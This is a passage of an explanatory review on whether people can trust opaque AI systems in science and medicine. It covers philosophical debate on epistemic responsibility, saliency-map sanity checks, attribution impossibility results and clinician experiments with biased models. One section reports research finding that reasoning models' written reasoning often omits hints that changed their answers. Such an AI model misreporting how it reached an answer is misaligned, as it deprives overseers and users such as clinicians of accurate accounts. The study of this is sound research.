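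One possible solution is to treat the scientist and the AI system as a single agent, with the scientist accountable for it. The philosophers Palermos and Pritchard accept such combinations only if the person can respond when something goes wrong. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but Koskinen worries about errors that are harder to spot. Andy Clark drops the requirement, pointing out that people do not usually monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that historians do not accept recollections without question, and that scientists have to justify their claims publicly, however they arrived at them. With an opaque classifier, scientists may have no independent justification to give.

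"Blind" seems too strong a word for reliance on a well-tested system. A biologist who has measured a classifier's error rate on 10,000 images has good evidence of its reliability, even though she can't see how it works. Koskinen's objection is more persuasive about value judgements. Developers may openly choose how cautious a cancer classifier should be overall, but training also determines which kinds of cell it tends to get wrong. Perhaps nobody chose that pattern of errors or can defend it.

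### Peters's reply and the later exchange

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, agrees with Rudin that simple, transparent models can often replace opaque ones. For cases where they cannot, he argues that Koskinen sets too high a standard for responsibility. On his account, developers could take responsibility for an opaque network without understanding everything that goes on inside it, because they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Parents, similarly, are commonly liable for damage done by a three-year-old whose brain they do not understand. Scientists' minds are also opaque, even to themselves, so if responsibility required full understanding, nobody could trust a scientist. Peters thinks that scientific communities adopted outside checks because minds are opaque,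 and that developers and independent auditors could do the same for AI.

The example of the child doesn't fully support Peters's argument. Because the parents are liable, the neighbours know who will pay for a broken window, but not how likely the child is to break one. The parents' liability gives the neighbours reason to be confident only if it makes the parents watch the child more closely. Likewise, a developer's liability gives users reason to trust a system only if it leads the developer to find and fix faults.

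Koskinen responded later in 2024. As quoted by Peters (2024) in *Living with Uncertainty*, she accepts that developers are morally and sometimes legally responsible for opaque tools, but denies that they can take "informed epistemic responsibility" for them. In her view, when a researcher classifies data, somebody must be able to state the criteria on request so that others can judge whether the choices were acceptable. She does not think post hoc explanations meet this requirement.

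Peters gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to the plaques, says that she trained on thousands of scans and cites her record of accuracy. Peters argues that if her colleagues accept this as justification, they could also accept an AI system's highlighted features, training details and measured accuracy. He proposes checking the highlighted features in several ways, such as hiding them and seeing whether the system's performance falls. He also argues that reliability alone is not enough, and that developers should work with scientific experts and provide explanations that are faithful enough for the study in question.

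Peters's position makes trust depend partly on explanations, so it is further from Shen's than it first appears. The comparison with the neuroradiologist is also imperfect because, as Peters acknowledged in his first paper, a researcher who has stated her reasons can hold herself to them in future, whereas developers would have to make an AI system do so.

*Of opaque oracles*, a later reply to Koskinen, offers a simpler solution. Its counterexample is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Nobody understands everything the network learned in training, but scientists can rely on it because researchers have tested it and others can trust those researchers to have tested it properly. Zakharova similarly argues in a preprint that AlphaFold's predictions can be scientific knowledge, despite their opacity, if they are properly integrated into the collective work of science.

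This solution keeps moral trust between people but places it in the testers, who can take responsibility for their tests without understanding the network. A track record also needs a community, because reported accuracy is good evidence only if the people who measured it were honest and competent. The solution is a weaker answer to Koskinen's worry about value judgements, unless the testers also examine which errors the system makes and whom they affect.

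### Explanations and shared practice

Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy of language suggests that explanations depend on communities too. Wittgenstein imagined someone teaching the invented word "tove" by pointing at a pencil. The learner might think the word means pencil, wood, round or hard. The teacher could add a rule for interpreting the gesture, but the learner could misinterpret that rule, and any rule added to explain that one. People still learn words by using them with others in particular activities, which Wittgenstein called language games.

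A heat map points to part of an image, but what it points to there can be ambiguous. Red at the base of a lung might mark cloudy tissue, the edge of the diaphragm or the brightness of that corner of the film. A written key would help, but a doctor could misread the key. On this argument, the map explains the diagnosis only to people who have learned together to read such maps and can correct one another's readings. If so, an explanation cannot be a basis for trust without such a community.

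In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) also applies Wittgenstein to explainable AI but concludes that nobody will ever fully explain a neural network. Demichelis argues that the network learned from examples, much as a child learns words, and that no set of rules captures what it learned. Demichelis comes closer to the argument about communities in observing that LIME's developers relied on people to judge whether its explanations were intelligible, and that an explanation suited to one community may not suit another.

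Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an explanation requires shared practice, not that shared practice makes it accurate. Astrologers agree on how to read birth charts and correct their students' mistakes, but this doesn't make their readings accurate. The argument also applies equally to test results and heat maps, because an accuracy of 94% means little unless radiologists broadly agree about what counts as pneumonia.

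### Trust as a moral relationship

Hardwig and Koskinen write about trust between scientists, but patients and the public also depend on AI systems and usually know far less about them. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, criticise frameworks such as the EU's for treating trust as something that engineers can design into a system and auditors can certify. In their account, a person who trusts accepts being vulnerable to others, who owe her honesty, commitment, responsiveness and respect in return. A patient whose hospital uses AI trusts or distrusts the hospital's managers, the developers and lawmakers, with whom she has an indirect relationship. Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are persons through their relationships with others. They recommend that developers work with affected communities throughout a system's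 life.

On this view, a person can reasonably distrust an AI system that passes every technical test. If an institution has spied on her community or discriminated against it, she has evidence about how that institution might use an accurate tool. Shen makes a similar distinction with nuclear weapons. One country may be sure that another's missiles work as advertised and still not trust that country with them.

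A good relationship is not evidence that the system works. Starke and colleagues, a panel of 18 experts, treat trust as a relationship that develops over time, and expect communication and good experiences with AI to matter most in winning users' trust. But they call trust warranted only if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, and a patient can have many pleasant experiences with an inaccurate system. Long consultation could also raise trust without improving the system. Consultation gives good reason to trust the system only if people's complaints lead to changes in it, or if the process uncovers errors that the developers had not looked for.

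### How communities go wrong

A community can share an error and build it into its tests. If radiologists all overlook the same early sign of a disease, a detector trained on their diagnoses will probably overlook it too, and a test against those diagnoses will score its misses as correct. Shen warns that flaws in influential deep-learning models for analysing biological images can also affect the training of later models and pass into other papers. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, adds that scientists have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they do not suit. She considers AI tools for evaluating research especially prone to this.

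Defenders of community practice reply that open criticism can expose shared errors. Such criticism works best when critics have evidence from outside the practice. Another ten radiologists looking at the same films may well repeat a colleague's mistake, but biopsies or a five-year follow-up of the patients could reveal it.

A system's track record can also look better because the people it fails have stopped using it. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, and its AI system is right for 95% of the 900 in the majority but only 70% of the 100 in a minority. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%, but if half of the minority leave, that rises to 93.7%, although the system has not improved for anyone. Shen describes a worse version, in which the minority's departure also removes their data from future training. Publishing accuracy for each group would reveal the gap, but someone has to decide which groups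 to count. Amugongo and colleagues would involve affected people in such decisions throughout, which is a better safeguard than inviting them to comment on a finished system.

People are especially tempted to rely on familiarity instead of evidence when a system works unsupervised. No radiologist looks at a film once the chest X-ray system clears it, so the department may not learn about a missed tumour until the patient returns with symptoms, if it learns at all. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the system is accurate.

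A regular outside audit would give much better evidence. Suppose that, at the hospital where 300 of every 1,000 films are abnormal, independent radiologists reread 100 randomly chosen cleared films each week. If the system performs as it did in Finland, they will find about one missed abnormality a month. If an update or a new scanner has cut the share of abnormal films it flags from 99.8% to 95%, they will find five or six a week.

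Sanctions give people a reason to act on such findings. A developer who has to compensate patients for missed tumours has more reason to look for faults, but also more reason to hide them, so liability works better if the developer does not control the audit. To test the system on unusual cases, auditors also need to run it at will, which a company can prevent by offering only limited access through a website. The auditors require some trust too, as the regress objection implies, but the hospital can check their work by slipping films with known abnormalities into the weekly sample.

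## Tests of whether explanations describe the model

Researchers can test an explanation method on a model they already know something about. For example, a faithful method should not produce the same heat maps on chest X-rays for a network that has learned nothing about pneumonia as for one that detects it well.

### How a gradient map works

Many saliency maps start from a gradient. Let x be an X-ray, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and let S(x) be the model's score for pneumonia. The map gives pixel i the value

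E_i(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x_i

A pixel's value is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter and all the others stay the same. If raising the brightness by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the value is about 3. The software computes a value for every pixel and colours the pixels with the largest values red, often regardless of sign.

The formula only describes very small changes. Suppose a model's risk score rises by one point as a blood marker goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. For a patient whose marker is at 2, the gradient is zero, although his score would be a point lower if he had none of the marker. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by comparing the input with a baseline b, such as a black image or a marker level of zero:

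E_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

The integral is the average gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the marker gets 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Other methods modify the gradient to get a cleaner map. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Guided Backprop discards negative values as it works back through the network. GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer, where each position summarises a patch of the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backprop map.

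### The randomisation test

A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on those weights:

1. Take a trained network and compute the map for an image.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers.
3. Compute the map for the same image again and measure how similar it is to the original.
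4. Repeat this one layer further down, and continue until all the weights are random.

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of Inception v3, a large image classifier, in 17 stages. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or clothing. By the end, nothing the network had learned was left, so a map of the pixels it used to recognise a bird should have changed a great deal. They compared the maps from before and after scrambling, measuring whether pixels kept the same order of importance and whether the maps looked alike.

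The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of the bird stayed visible through many stages of randomizing the weights, but which pixels counted for the bird and which counted against it became random almost at once. The outline stayed visible because integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the image (or its difference from the baseline), which preserves the bird's shape whatever the gradient is.

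In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit in each image. The maps from integrated gradients changed, but the researchers thought an analyst judging by eye could still mistake them for legitimate explanations.

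"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. The output looked strikingly similar to the maps from the methods that failed. A doctor could easily find an edge detector's picture of a chest X-ray convincing because it would show the borders of the lungs and heart, but she would learn nothing from it about the diagnostic model.

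### Replies to the test

Guided Backprop may have failed partly because of the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the correct map for a random network may well do so too. The two maps would then match even if the method were faithful to both networks.

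Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group of categories. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. It did as well on these tasks as the plain gradient. These results suggest that the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, though Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map has to depend on the model.

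A method that painted random dots over each image would also score very well on a randomization test, because two sets of random dots have nothing in common. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this for one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. They add that gradients in common types of network resemble noise, which would help explain why gradient maps score so well.

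Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes change little when a network's higher layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no higher layer can respond to it either, so the lake should stay blank on the map. This argument does not cover the case where every layer is random, and Guided Backprop failed the test even then. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies in that case, because the map of a completely random network can also highlight the only object in a picture.

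Binder and colleagues got a different ranking from a different kind of test. They used blurred patches to cover the parts of each image that a map marked as important, then measured how far the model's score fell. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's score among the pixels by working back one layer at a time. But the covered images are unlike any the model was trained on, and its score may fall for that reason alone.

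Researchers still use the randomisation test, but usually as one check among several. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of faithfulness and notes that it can be applied to other kinds of explanation than feature attributions. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of satellite and aerial images, uses a newer version:

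score = [C(map of random model) − C(map of trained model)] / C(map of trained model)

Here C measures how complex a map is. A method that always produced noise would score about zero because its maps would be equally complex for both models, so this version avoids the problem with random dots. It relies on maps becoming more complex when the weights are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests this may happen because random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

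*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand. The checks do seem insufficient, but failing them should rule a method out only if the correct map should have changed under randomisation.

### Disagreement between methods

Methods that pass the same tests can still explain the same output differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had come across such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that practitioners then have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any. A clinician with two conflicting heat maps is in the same position.

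Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. In the blood marker example, the gradient is 0 and integrated gradients gives 1. Both are correct, because a slightly lower marker level would not change the patient's risk score, but having no marker would lower it by a point. A display that only called the marker "important" or "unimportant" would hide this difference.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function near the input. They differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they penalise errors. A doctor could in principle choose the method that suits her question, but she would have to know what "nearby" means for each one, and a coloured overlay does not show this.

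*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, which might make the models easier to explain. But agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods that trace the edges in an image will agree whatever the model does.

### Why attributions can mislead about behaviour

Doctors often want to know how a model's output would change if something about the patient changed, for example whether the patient's risk score would be lower if a blood marker fell. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

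The problem appears even in models with a single feature. The table shows the risk scores that two hypothetical models give at different levels of a blood marker. The patient's level is 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Marker level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 (patient) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution at level 2 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives the marker an attribution of 1 in both models, because the score is one point higher at the patient's level than at the baseline. But a slightly lower marker level would reduce the score in model A and increase it in model B, and a doctor who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model she is using.

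The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

Σ_j φ_j = S(x) − average of S over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model adds together separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's contribution over different combinations of the other features.

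Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about. They also assume that the model could be any function in a fairly rich class. The class must include functions that behave near the patient's value in either of the ways the doctor is trying to tell apart, and that consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. The methods do work for linear models, which cannot represent them.

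Suppose the doctor uses some rule to decide from the attribution whether the score is rising or falling at the patient's level. Let sensitivity be her chance of recognising a falling score and specificity her chance of recognising a rising one, each for the model that suits her rule worst. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and always answering "falling" gives 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. No way of reading the attribution guarantees that the two add up to more than 100%.

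This result concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on networks produced by training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted the change in output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in nearly all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image experiments may underestimate what a doctor could learn from an attribution map, however, because they treated single pixels as features and a doctor looks at regions.

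Researchers draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that found SHAP-style values near zero for certain eligibility criteria and concluded that these criteria had no effect on the trial's survival results. A value near zero does not establish this, because a feature's effects can cancel out in the average.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly. To find out whether a detector responds to a watermark, researchers can change the watermark's pixels many times and record the output. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, enough runs will find any effect above a chosen size. In one example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of such effects and give no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is better for checking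 a specific suspicion than for an open-ended search. This is the kind of behavioural test that Shen thinks is sufficient for trust.

Correlated features cause another difficulty. Suppose two blood markers of inflammation rise and fall together. One model might rely mostly on the first marker and another on the second, and both could be equally accurate. If a hospital switches between the models, a ranking of the two markers must either change or be wrong about one of the models. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the markers unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) centers on this result and gives a computer-checked proof. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that a given hospital's models satisfy them. The result also doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for one fixed model.

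### When an explanation is informative

A person who already knows something about a model can learn more from an explanation of it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this observation into a definition. Suppose a doctor knows that the model belongs to some class of functions F and has seen its output for one patient. Let F_predict be the functions in F that give this output, and let F_explain be those that also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if

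R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict)

R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels on n randomly chosen cases. If the explanation leaves R_n unchanged, the remaining functions can fit other patients' cases as well as before. For example, an "explanation" that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful but doesn't rule out any functions.

For a linear model, the gradient and the output for one patient together determine the output for every other patient. But if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient at one patient tells us nothing about the outputs for others. Changing such a function in a tiny region around the patient can produce any gradient there without affecting its outputs for other patients. Even a function that is almost a straight line can have tiny, steep wiggles, so its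 gradient at one point may not reflect its overall slope. This fits a result by Bilodeau and colleagues, who find that the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. The result for SHAP holds even though SHAP takes account of the model's behaviour far from the patient. An anchor is a rule such as "if temperature is above 38 and oxygen is below 92, the model predicts pneumonia", together with the share of cases in which it holds. A counterfactual is a similar case that gets a different answer, such as the same patient with an oxygen level of 95.

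| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any bounded differentiable function | The gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | The rule covers some share of cases, even for trees of any depth |
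| Some nearby counterfactual | A tree of any depth or any bounded continuous function | The tree has limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | The model is a tree of any depth or a bounded continuous function |

Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals are more informative because they describe a whole region. If the nearest case with a different answer is some distance away, every closer case must get the same answer as the patient. In practice, software searches for a nearby counterfactual but does not guarantee that it is the nearest.

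The theorems assume that inputs vary continuously, that outputs are bounded and that the software computes the explanations exactly. Some of the positive results also need n to be large enough, and all of them require that cases can occur anywhere in the input space. Real data often violate this last condition. If two features always move together, a developer can change the SHAP values by changing the model's output for combinations that never occur, without changing any prediction for a real patient.

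The main difficulty in applying the theorems is deciding which class of functions a real neural network belongs to. It could in principle represent very complicated functions, but training may favour simpler ones. Günther and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition only separates informative from uninformative explanations and does not measure how much people learn from them, so an explanation could count as informative and still be of little use to a doctor.

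They conclude that a developer has to supply further information by guaranteeing either that the model is simple or that its explanations differ only slightly between similar cases. Without such a guarantee, they find it hard to imagine that present methods could be appropriate for audits or for high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act. Somebody would have to verify the guarantee, as with the contracts that Natarajan and colleagues propose.

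The results apply even when the developer is honest. A dishonest developer can also make a biased model's explanations look harmless. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether outsiders could catch misleading explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received and checking them for consistency. A patient with only one explanation can't do this alone, because there is nothing to compare it with. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries the pooled check takes.

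### Finding hidden flaws

An imperfect explanation can still expose a bad model, as when one showed that a husky classifier was detecting snow. But Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow because they had put it there. Users who worry about a real system usually don't know what to look for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They altered training images so that models would learn to rely on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanied the right answer in the training data but had no real connection to it. They then tried three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, measures of whether a model uses a named concept, and lists of the training examples that most influenced an output. None was effective at detecting the cue when the user did not know it in advance, especially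 if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated that a sound model relied on a spurious cue.

False alarms matter because most models may not have the flaw being tested for. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models rely on a hidden cue, and a method flags 80% of these but also 40% of the others. It will flag 80 flawed models and 360 sound ones, so only about 18% of the models it flags will rely on the cue.

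*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some methods may be able to detect unknown spurious cues. It compares explanations from models that rely on a spurious cue with those from models that do not. This can show that the explanations contain a trace of the cue, but a hospital with one detector usually has no version without the cue to compare it with.

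Researchers have nevertheless found flaws that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. Heat maps showed that it responded to a photographer's tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it called a car a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of one. They also developed a way to sort large numbers of heat maps into groups, so that a person could look at a few typical maps from each group and notice odd ones.

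In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar problem in medicine. Their networks detected COVID-19 very accurately in X-rays from the same sources as the training data but did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. Saliency maps highlighted the text markers that technicians place on films, as well as areas near the edges. The positive and negative films in the training data came from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising a film's source. When the researchers altered such features in the films, the networks' outputs changed.

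In both cases, the cue was easy to see on a map because it was visible and confined to a small part of the image. A blurred background, which is spread over the whole image, would be much harder to spot. The researchers also had time to study many maps, and they treated what they saw as a hypothesis, which they confirmed by changing the image and running the model again. DeGrave and colleagues also had the poor results on outside films, which would have been reason enough not to use the networks even without the maps. The maps helped to explain the failure, which is useful to a developer who wants to collect better data.

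A doctor who glances at one saliency map before prescribing might notice that it highlights a technician's marker, but she cannot remove the marker and rerun the model.

### Tests of features inside the network

Some researchers try to explain what the parts of a network do rather than explain a single output. A feature visualisation is an image generated to make one part of the network respond as strongly as possible. If the image is full of fur and pointed ears, people may conclude that this part detects cats.

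Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, tested such conclusions by comparing how a network processes these artificial images with how it processes ordinary photographs that activate the same part. The two kinds of image produced quite different activity through much of the network. A visualisation may therefore show what can activate part of the network without showing how the network recognises a real cat. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that visualisations can reliably predict a network's behaviour only under strong assumptions about the function it computes. Günther and colleagues later found something similar for explanations of single outputs.

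The most prominent tool of this kind for language models is the sparse autoencoder. When a language model processes a word, it produces a long list of internal numbers. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild this list using a few "features" from a large dictionary. One feature might be active when the text is about courts and another when it is in French. Researchers often have another language model write a description of each feature, then score how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

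The randomisation test also applies here. Researchers can train an autoencoder on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing about courts or French. If high scores showed that a model had learned meaningful concepts, the random model's features should score much worse than a trained model's. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores did not separate the two kinds of model (a transformer is the type of network behind most language models).

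A plausible reason is that the text has structure. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "court" and another program can describe it correctly. The description would be accurate about when the feature is active but would not show anything the model had learned. Similarly, the edge detector's maps show real edges in the image.

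The result weakens the scores as evidence, but it doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. Researchers could still show that a feature is meaningful by changing it and finding that the model's behaviour changes as the feature's description predicts. Another paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), examines whether these autoencoders do better than random alternatives, which was still an open question that year.

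### Whether displayed reasoning is faithful

Displayed reasoning looks more like a human explanation than a heat map does, and because it comes before the answer, it could be part of how the model reaches that answer. It could also leave out something that affected the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer to B, they check whether the displayed reasoning mentions the hint.

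*Lie to Me* (2026) reports such a test on 12 reasoning models, language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Hints influenced 10,276 responses, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). In the other 30%, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that didn't mention the hint.

| Model | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
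| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |

The table shows eight of the 12 models. Models from the same developer can differ widely, so a good result for one DeepSeek model doesn't mean another will do as well. The measurements date from March 2026, and newer models could be better or worse.

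The figures also depend on how acknowledgements are judged. Those in the table come from a Claude Sonnet model acting as judge. A separate two-stage procedure gave 94.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 71.9% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, a gap of 23 percentage points instead of four. A buyer comparing models by these scores would need to know that the same judge had scored all of them.

Mentioning a hint is also a low standard. A model might write that it noticed the expert's opinion but reached B independently, when it would have chosen C without the hint. The test can show that reasoning is unfaithful in particular cases, but a high score doesn't establish that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. A low score also doesn't show that the model ignores its written reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints.

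Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to someone who can check it. A nurse who asks for a child's dose of paracetamol can look up the dose per kilogram, confirm the child's weight and repeat the multiplication. If all three are right, so is the answer, however the model reached it. She needs the reasoning to be faithful when she cannot check the steps herself, for example if the assistant recommends one of two drugs after "weighing the risks". The reasoning may then be convincing but leave out that the model chose the drug because her question mentioned it first.

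## Experiments on explanations for predictions and diagnoses

To find out whether explanations improve people's decisions, researchers give people explanations and count how many of their decisions are right. Tests of the explanation methods alone cannot settle this, because a doctor can misread a faithful heat map, and an unfaithful one can still help her notice a shadow she had missed.

### The standard experiment

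In the usual design, people judge a set of cases alone, with an AI system's answer, and with the answer plus an explanation. The researchers know the right answer to every case and make sure the AI gets some cases wrong. Sometimes the same people go through all three conditions, and sometimes the researchers randomly choose who sees explanations.

Comparing people who have the AI's help with people who work alone measures the combined effect of the AI's answer and its explanation. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see both with people who see only the answer.

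Let q be the share of cases the AI gets right, and let a and b be the shares of its right and wrong answers that people accept. On yes-or-no questions,

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

An explanation that only makes people more compliant raises both a and b, as in the earlier illustrative calculation. Cases with wrong advice are decisive because people who have understood something about the AI's errors should accept fewer wrong answers, while those who have only become more compliant will accept more.

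Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, asked 121 clinicians who see patients remotely to judge from symptoms and a photograph whether patients had strep throat. Each clinician judged four cases with the Centor score, a standard checklist, and four with an AI's answer plus supporting information, such as similar cases. The clinicians were more accurate with the AI, but it was a mock-up that always gave the right answer, so agreeing with it more often necessarily made them more accurate.

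The experiment is more useful as an example of how trust and reliance can diverge. The clinicians agreed with the AI more than with the Centor score, but said they trusted the AI less and more often wanted an in-person test to confirm its result.

### Accurate and biased advice about respiratory failure

Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues directly tested the effects of wrong advice in an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states and gave them nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that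 pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

The main comparison used eight of the cases. Clinicians diagnosed two without AI and were right 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The other six came with a model's ratings of the three diagnoses. Three of these used a reasonably accurate model, and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to see heat maps over the X-rays as well.

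The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to +7.2. The heat maps may have slightly reduced accuracy, or they may have recovered more than half of the loss. Even a 7.2-point gain would not have returned the clinicians to the accuracy they had without AI.

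These figures give a rough estimate of how much bad advice cancels the benefit of good advice. Without heat maps, a clinician gains 2.9 points on cases with the standard model and loses 11.3 on cases with the biased one, so she breaks even if 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, of the outputs come from the biased model. With heat maps, the break-even share is 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%. That improvement would be worthwhile, but it may not be real, because the intervals for the standard model overlap widely and heat maps did not significantly reduce the loss with the biased model.

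The clinicians could have seen the problem in the heat maps, which, according to the University of Michigan, highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. They were in much the same position as Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist, who sees that a classifier has relied on something other than the lesion and keeps his own diagnosis. If the clinicians had ignored the biased model, they would have avoided the whole 11.3-point loss.

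Ribeiro and colleagues' students did much better than the clinicians, noticing that a model was relying on the snow behind a husky. But the students looked at ten explanations together and had to judge the model, while the clinicians saw three biased outputs and had to judge a patient each time. Snow is also easier to recognise as a mistake than low bone density, which a clinician might take for a general sign of age and frailty. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

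### Two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays

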